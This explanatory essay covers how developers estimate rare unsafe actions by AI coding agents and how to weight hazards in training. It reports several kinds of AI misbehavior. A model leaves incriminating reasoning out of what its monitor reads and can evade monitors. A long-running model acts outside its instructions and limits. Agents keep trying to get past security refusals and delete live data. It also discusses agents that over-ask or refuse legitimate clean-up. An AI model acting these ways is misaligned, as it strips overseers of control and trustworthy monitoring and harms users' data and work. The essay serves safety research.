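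In September, OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to simulate GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rate may have fallen by less than half, because OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. In the extreme case, if the monitor's recall were half as high for Astra as for Sol, flags would halve without any improvement in behavior. OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to try, so the effect on ordinary work could be much smaller.

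### Situations missing from the old logs

A new model can also encounter situations that its predecessor never did, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. During internal use, the model acted outside its instructions and limits in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, built new evaluations from these failures, improved the model's training and added the trajectory monitor.

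The episode shows how logs from a less persistent model could mislead a developer, but it is not a direct test of deployment simulation, which OpenAI does not mention in its account. OpenAI also did not publish how many failures occurred or how much employees had used the model, so there is no rate to compare with a forecast. One of its published examples came from an internal evaluation rather than ordinary work.

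The rate of unsafe actions is an average over kinds of situation:

unsafe actions per session = sum over all kinds of situation (how often the new model meets it × the new model's chance of acting unsafely in it)

If a simulation only tests the new model in situations from the old logs, it uses the old model's frequencies in this formula. Suppose the frequencies per 10,000 sessions are as follows:

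| Situation | Old model | New model | New model's chance of acting unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request to delete something | 200 | 200 | 2% |
| First refusal by a security restriction | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Still trying after an hour of refusals | 0 | 20 | 50% |

The simulation would predict 4 + 1 = 5 unsafe actions per 10,000 sessions, but the true number would be 4 + 1 + 10 = 15. More logs from the old model wouldn't help, because it always stopped trying before the hour had passed. A simulation could in principle let the new model continue for that long, but the tool simulator would have to generate an hour of believable refusals and determine whether the restriction eventually fails.

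Hazards that come from users should carry over better. If people make vague requests or leave passwords in project folders, they will probably do the same with the next model, at least at first. A developer can count these situations in the old logs and use the count as part of its estimate for the new model. The developer needs trajectories from the new model to estimate hazards that depend on what the agent does, such as repeated attempts to get past a restriction.

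Limited internal use of the new model can supply the missing trajectories. OpenAI recreated a small set of the environments in which the long-running model had misbehaved and let it run again under new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The model didn't always repeat the original action, partly because the environments were imperfect copies. Such a test can show whether a safeguard handles a known failure, but not how often that failure would happen.

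OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. Without the number of sessions, we can't use the rule of three to turn that into an upper bound. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had made a period of restricted use part of its process for Astra models by September. It also required the models to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use them widely as coding agents.

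### Estimating very rare failures

Even in a situation that appears in the logs, an agent may act unsafely so rarely that 1,000 replays of the situation would produce no unsafe action. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such low probabilities by altering a copy of the model so that the unsafe action becomes common, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

One correction is importance sampling, which counts each failure in proportion to how much less likely it is under the real model:

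estimated rate = (1 ÷ number of runs) × sum over all failures (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered model)

Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each of those failing responses is 10,000 times less likely under the real model. The real model's estimated failure rate is then 100 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in 100,000. At that rate, finding one failure by running the real model would take about 100,000 runs on average.

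The altered model must fail in all the ways that the real one does. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong branches with a single command 0.2 times per 100,000 runs and with a short script 0.8 times. If the altered model only ever uses the single command, the estimate will be 0.2 instead of 1.0. The developer may not notice the error, because the sampled failures may all look consistent.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by adjusting the real model's weights. One objective pushes the model toward the failure, and a second limits how far it moves from the original. The procedure strengthens that limit when a few responses begin to dominate the estimate, which is one sign that the altered model covers the failures poorly. The procedure can start without any examples of the failure, but it needs a signal that measures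 progress toward it. A useful signal could be difficult to find for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as deleting important data.

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million that depended on whether certain tokens (words or parts of words) appeared in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation needed to adjust the model. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. An estimate this rough is still useful when there would otherwise be none. But the two models tested, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, are tiny by current standards, and the appearance of a chosen word is much easier to define than an agent's misuse of a password.

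For failures that safety training has made rare, there is a more direct way to alter the model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare the model before and after such training and measure how the training changed the probability of each next token. They then reverse the change and keep going in the same direction, beyond the original model, until the failure is common:

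log probability = original model's log probability + α × (original − trained) + a constant

The term in parentheses is the difference between the two models' log probabilities for the token, and the constant makes the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, setting it to 0 gives the original, and positive values amplify the failure.

In their main example, they had trained a model called Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead. At α = 4.5, the altered model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12.1%. The researchers used the token probabilities in those 124 failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with α at that point. They then extended the trend back to the trained model:

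rate at −1 = rate at 4.5 × e^(−5.5 × slope)

An invented slope of 1.7 would give about one failure in 95,000 runs, while a slope of 1.9 would give about one in 285,000. A small error in the slope can therefore change the estimate threefold, and the trend may not stay straight when extended that far.

Despite this, 37 of the method's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate measured by brute force. The method worked for failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 and required judging at most about 1,000 runs. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same runs. It was more accurate for short expressions, which fail in only one way. For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, extending the trend avoided some large errors.

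These methods estimate how often a model fails in response to a given prompt, which is the chance of an unsafe action given the situation in the three-factor identity. Suppose a developer finds that its agent deletes shared branches in one of every 100,000 runs after a certain vague request. If such requests occur in 20 of every 1,000 sessions, the developer should expect one deletion in 5 million sessions. If they occur in only 2 of every 1,000, it should expect one in 50 million. Amplification doesn't measure how often the requests occur. Yang and colleagues likewise hold the input fixed and note that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs.

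A developer could combine amplification with logs by taking hazardous situations from an earlier model's use and estimating the new model's failure rate in each. It would need to include many situations, because one may account for most of the risk. Suppose 100 situations are equally common, and 99 have a failure rate of one in a million while the other has a rate of one in 1,000. That one produces about 91% of the failures, and a developer who tested ten of the 100 at random would have a 90% chance of missing it.

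Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling conversations in which misbehavior is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of logged sessions include a request to delete something. If the developer makes these sessions half of its sample and counts each as one fiftieth of a session, it gets 50 times as many chances to observe a mistaken deletion from the same number of runs. But the researchers warn that neither this method nor similar corrections will be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that the old conversations don't bring out.

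## How is an early count turned into a training weight?

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts practice tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers oversample hazards in these tasks because the agent would otherwise meet too few to learn from.

Suppose a developer wants its agent to be careful when a user asks it to clear out test data but the database the agent can reach is live. The developer includes this hazard in 5,000 of 100,000 training sessions. Unless the developer corrects for this with an importance weight, the agent will learn as if 1 session in 20 were dangerous.

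### Deriving the weight

Let p be the hazard's frequency in deployment and q its frequency in training. If H is the average penalty in hazardous sessions and O is the average penalty in ordinary ones, then:

average penalty in deployment = p × H + (1 − p) × O

average penalty in training = q × H + (1 − q) × O

To turn the second line into the first, the developer multiplies the penalty in each hazardous session by p ÷ q and the penalty in each ordinary session by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q). The importance weight of a hazardous session is therefore:

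w = p ÷ q

If p is 1 in 100,000 and q is 5%, w is 0.00001 ÷ 0.05, or 0.0002. The weight of an ordinary session is about 1.05. The 5,000 hazardous sessions together then count as one session, the average number of hazardous sessions in 100,000 sessions of normal use.

On average, the weights cancel the oversampling. The developer gains precision, because the hazard's small contribution now comes from 5,000 varied examples instead of whichever one was sampled by chance.

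*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) used the same pair of weights. One test simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days and corrected for the difference. It quickly settled on an estimate of the network's value, while the standard method's estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same answer. The algorithm only evaluated a fixed plan for running the network, but *FIRE* (2022) applied the same correction to an algorithm that learns what to do.

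Frank and colleagues assumed that the true probability of a rare event is known, but a developer with only an early count doesn't know it. They expected that learning it from data "may be difficult". They also assumed that rare events don't depend on what the agent does, but a persistent agent can bring about some of its own hazards.

### When the early count is zero

Suppose employees run 20,000 sessions with the agent and none includes a live database that the agent could mistake for a test copy. The true rate is 1 in 100,000 sessions, but the developer doesn't know that. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per 10,000 sessions and a weight of 0.003, fifteen times the weight at the true rate.

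If the developer takes the zero count literally, p is zero and so is the weight. The 5,000 hazardous practice sessions then have no effect on training, and the agent's weighted score is the same whether it deletes live data in all of them or none.

The agent might still keep some caution from earlier training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, using a language model to imitate the agents' tools, and the agents kept 84% of the safety gains. However, safety had carried weight in their earlier training, and a good average could hide the loss of caution about one rare hazard.

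There are several ways to avoid a zero weight. To compare them, suppose the hazardous sessions look exactly like the ordinary ones, so the agent must learn either to always ask before deleting or never to ask. The agent loses 1 point for a needless question and 10,000 points for deleting live data, which it always does if it doesn't ask.

Over 1,000 training sessions, an agent that always asks loses about 1,000 points after weighting. An agent that never asks loses 50 × w × 10,000 points, because 50 of the sessions are hazardous and each has weight w. If w is above 0.002, the agent therefore learns to ask.

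| How the developer sets the weight | Hazards assumed per 100,000 sessions | Weight | Cost of never asking | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate, if known | 1 | 0.0002 | 100 | Never ask |
| Zero count taken literally | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never ask |
| Jeffreys estimate | 2.5 | 0.0005 | 250 | Never ask |
| Minimum weight of 0.001 | 5 | 0.001 | 500 | Never ask |
| Upper bound | 15 | 0.003 | 1,500 | Always ask |
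| No correction | 5,000 | 1 | 500,000 | Always ask |

At the true rate, 10 million sessions after launch would include about 100 live databases. An agent that always asks would save them, but it would ask about 100,000 needless questions for each one, ten times what the developer considers worthwhile. If the true rate were at the upper bound, there would be 1,500 live databases and about 6,700 needless questions for each, which the developer would accept. Using the upper bound therefore protects databases in case the true rate is high, but it means more interruptions for users. If the grader rewarded refusing instead of asking, the agent would refuse legitimate clean-up requests.

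One point per interruption may be too small a penalty, because an agent that asks too often may teach its users to approve prompts without reading them. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many approval prompts.

The Jeffreys estimate leads to the right choice here, but when no cases have been seen, it depends only on the number of sessions. After 20,000 sessions without a case, it assigns the same rate to a common mistake and to one that is almost impossible. After only 2,000, the estimate would be ten times as high, and the agent would learn to ask.

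A minimum weight is simpler and keeps the hazard in training whatever the count, but it still implies a frequency. If hazards make up 5% of training, a weight of 0.001 implies one hazard in 20,000 sessions. If they make up 10%, the same weight implies one in 10,000. Frank and colleagues instead set a minimum on how often the simulation produces rare events. This keeps those events in training without biasing the result, but the weight still has to come from a known probability.

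Both the Jeffreys estimate and the upper bound overstate the total rate when a developer applies them separately to many kinds of hazard. Suppose there are 100 kinds and the 20,000 sessions include none of them. The upper bounds for the 100 kinds add up to 1.5%, or one hazard in every 67 sessions. But 20,000 sessions at that rate would have included about 300 hazards. The developer should estimate one rate for all 100 kinds together, then use judgment to divide it among them.

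### Adding severity

The table assumes a reward that treats a deletion as 10,000 times as bad as a needless question. If the grader only marks each session as a pass or a fail, both mistakes cost the same. The developer can then put severity into the weight instead:

w = s × p ÷ q

Here, s is the severity of the harm relative to a needless question. If s is 10,000 and p is the true rate, the weight is 2, so each hazardous session counts twice. The developer should include severity in either the reward or the weight, but not both. Including it in both would make a deletion 100 million times as bad as a question.

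Some training algorithms largely remove differences in severity from the reward. *RUBAS* (2026) describes safety training for agents with GRPO, a popular algorithm that has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores. The usual version divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores, so a deletion penalized by 10,000 points has the same effect as one penalized by 1 point if all other attempts at the task score zero. A weight applied after this division still affects training.

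Developers can also use severity to decide how many hazards to include in training. Frank and colleagues found that the best sampling rate for a rare event depends on its probability multiplied by its effect on the total reward. In the example, an agent that never asks loses an average of 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1 points per session to deletions. If an ordinary session is worth 1 point, the hazard accounts for 0.1 of 1.1 points, and the formula gives it a share of about 9% of training. At the upper bound, the share would be 60%.

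Multiplying by severity doesn't correct a zero count, because 10,000 × 0 is still zero. It also adds a second uncertain number to the weight. If the developer rated a deletion as bad as 100,000 needless questions, even a weight based on the Jeffreys estimate would train the agent to ask every time.

### Do neural networks respond to the weights?

The derivation shows how the weights change the average penalty, but a large network may not respond as expected. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights made a difference early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the images, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The effect also faded in BERT, a language model that they trained to recognize paraphrases.

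Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it no longer has to trade one mistake against another, so the weights on those examples have little further effect. Similarly, if every live database had "production" in its name, an agent could ask only in those sessions, which would be the best policy at any weight above zero. The weight matters most when the agent can't tell the cases apart or hasn't finished learning.

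Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which discourages large values in the network, restored some of the weights' effect. But how much the weights mattered then depended on how strong the regularization was, and developers usually set that for other reasons. Xu, Ye and Ruan later developed a theory of why the effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

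Newer evidence comes from language models, which usually don't see the same text hundreds of times. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) trained models on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, and varied only the weight on each kind of text. Compared with equal weights, weights that adapted during training raised the score on a school mathematics test by 12 points and on a general knowledge test by 0.8. Weights can therefore make a large difference, although these were based on the model's current errors on each kind of text, not on frequencies in deployment.

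*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) found less benefit from weights based on a ratio of frequencies. The researchers trained models on simple mathematical tasks such as linear regression. Reweighting helped a little when the test tasks were very different from the training tasks, and in one of the two settings it made practically no difference.

None of these experiments trained an agent by reinforcement learning. Before relying on a weight, a developer should train one version of the agent at a rate of 0.0002 and another at 0.003, then measure how often each asks in ordinary and hazardous sessions. If the two behave alike, the fifteenfold uncertainty about the rate may not matter much for that hazard.

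### Discounting evidence from staff

The estimates in the table treat 20,000 employee sessions as if outside users had run them. Employees differ from later users, so the developer may want to give their sessions less weight. A power prior can do this. Chen and Ibrahim's *Power prior distributions for regression models* proposed it for using data from earlier studies. The power prior raises the likelihood of the earlier data (the probability of those data at each possible rate) to a power a between 0 and 1.

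For a simple count, this multiplies both the number of hazards k and the number of sessions N by a. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the estimate becomes:

estimated rate = (a × k + ½) ÷ (a × N + 1)

If a is 0.1, the 20,000 internal sessions count as 2,000. The estimate rises from 2.5 to 25 per 100,000 sessions and the weight from 0.0005 to 0.005, so the agent now learns to ask every time. The upper bound also rises tenfold, to 150 per 100,000 sessions.

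The estimate rises because the developer has less evidence against a high rate, not because outside users are known to be at greater risk. If staff had met the hazard in 200 of the 20,000 sessions, the estimate would be about 1% with or without the discount. It would stay near 1% even if outside users met the hazard ten times as often. A developer that knows how its staff differ from outside users should first reweight by user group, then use the discount for the remaining uncertainty.

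Drug regulators face a similar problem when they use adult trials to judge a medicine for children. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that adult data given full weight would often overwhelm the results from children, whatever those results were. It tells drug companies to consider how similar the populations and treatment conditions are, whether the studies measured outcomes the same way, and how recent the data are. A developer could ask the same about staff sessions, including whether employees used the same permission mode as later users and whether the agent has changed since.

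These comparisons don't produce a number, so the discount is a judgment. Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, in *The Power Prior*, describe it as the only part of the method that someone has to choose subjectively, and recommend trying several values, including 0 and 1. With no hazards in 20,000 sessions, the results are:

| Discount (a) | Sessions counted | Estimate per 100,000 sessions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
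| 1 | 20,000 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 249 | 0.05 |

At a discount of 0, the estimate comes from the prior alone, which implies that half of all sessions are hazardous. A developer that trusts its staff data so little needs a more realistic prior.

*Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* describes how to make the judgment easier by finding the discount at which the decision changes. Here that discount is about 0.25, so the developer only needs to decide whether 20,000 staff sessions are worth more or less than 5,000 sessions with outside users, without defending an exact figure.

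The developer could also use the data to set the discount, giving staff sessions less weight if outside users turn out to meet the hazard at a different rate. The FDA notes that such methods offer some protection when old and new data conflict. With rare hazards, though, a conflict may take a long time to appear. If outside users met the hazard once in 2,000 sessions on average, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 of their sessions, and that result would appear to agree with the staff's record. Pawel, Aust and colleagues also show, in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, that one common version discounts the old data even if the new data match them perfectly.

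### Updating the weight as access widens

Ibrahim and colleagues allow a separate discount for each earlier set of data, which suits a staged release. Suppose the developer counts staff sessions at a tenth, research preview sessions at half and general release sessions in full. With invented counts, the estimate changes as follows:

| Evidence added | Sessions | Hazards | Discount | New estimate per 100,000 sessions | New weight |
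|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 20,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| Research preview | 30,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.0012 |
| Start of general release | 500,000 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.00023 |

For the last row, the calculation is (½ + 0 + 0.5 + 5) ÷ (1 + 2,000 + 15,000 + 500,000). The preview lowers the estimate even though it includes the first known hazard, because it also adds the equivalent of 15,000 sessions. At that point, the weight falls below 0.002, and the agent would no longer learn to ask every time.

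The choice of discount also matters less as the developer gathers more evidence. If the developer counted the staff sessions in full, the final estimate would be 1.1 instead of 1.2.

A new weight affects only later training. An agent trained on the staff estimate will keep asking needless questions through the preview unless the developer retrains it or changes its instructions. The developer also has to recalculate the weight whenever it changes the training mix. If hazards rose from 5% to 25% of training, the weight would need to be a fifth as large.

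These updates should count hazardous situations, not unsafe actions. If the training works, the number of live databases the agent deletes falls to zero. A developer that used this number as p would set the weight to zero, and its next model might lose the caution that had prevented the deletions. The number of live databases the agent could have deleted doesn't fall when the agent becomes more careful.

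### Should frequency affect the weight of a catastrophe?

One could object that how often a catastrophic situation arises shouldn't affect how hard a developer trains against it. The rarity of a situation doesn't make it more acceptable for an agent to delete a company's live data without permission. An early count can also be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so with an importance weight, how the agent handles the worst outcomes depends on one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. The developer could instead train the agent until it meets a limit that doesn't depend on the hazard rate, such as one unsafe action per 10,000 hazardous situations.

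Yang and colleagues take the opposite view, that safe deployment depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, not whether they can. They argue that developers need rates to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to concentrate fixes and human oversight. Even the proposed limit is hard to choose without a rate. A limit of one unsafe action per 10,000 encounters with the hazard allows one per billion sessions if the hazard arises once in 100,000 sessions, but one per million if it arises once in 100.

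The limit also doesn't account for the burden on everyone else. In the example, the agent can't tell live databases from test copies, so it could meet the limit only by asking in nearly every session.

The objection is convincing for hazards that the agent can recognize. Caution in those situations has little effect on the agent's other work, so the developer can give them a high weight without knowing the rate. For hazards that look like ordinary work, somebody has to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one accident, and that depends on how often the hazard occurs. It may be better to make the hazard recognizable, for example by having the agent check whether a database is live before it deletes anything. Such a check is quick and the user never sees it, so it is much less disruptive than a question.

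### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published training weights based on counts from early use. Developers disclose little about their training mixes, so some may use such weights privately. The nearest published account is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). According to the card, OpenAI added conflicting edits to the model's training because its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. The card doesn't give the share of training sessions with such edits or how heavily they were weighted.

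In published work, researchers mostly choose training mixes by how well the trained model performs. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) surveys methods that set weights using a validation set or experiments on small models. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied an optimization method to Tulu 3, a public set of training data, and raised the share of safety examples from 4.65% to 25.25%. In the *RUBAS* training set, 2,000 of the 2,353 cases are harmful and only 118, or 5%, are benign cases included to keep the agent useful and limit needless refusals. These benign cases make up about the same share of training as the hazards in the example, which shows how much a safety mix can differ from ordinary use.

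Developers have published accounts of turning incidents into tests. OpenAI built evaluations from its long-running model's failures and found that improving on them also led to safer behavior in real use. It also found that its models forgot instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them.

A developer can build a test like this from one incident, without knowing how often it happens. But a test of that one situation can't show how much caution is too much. OpenAI approached that problem by trial and error, starting with deliberately conservative safeguards and then adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This works without an estimate of the hazard rate because needless interruptions are common enough to observe directly, even among a small group of employees.
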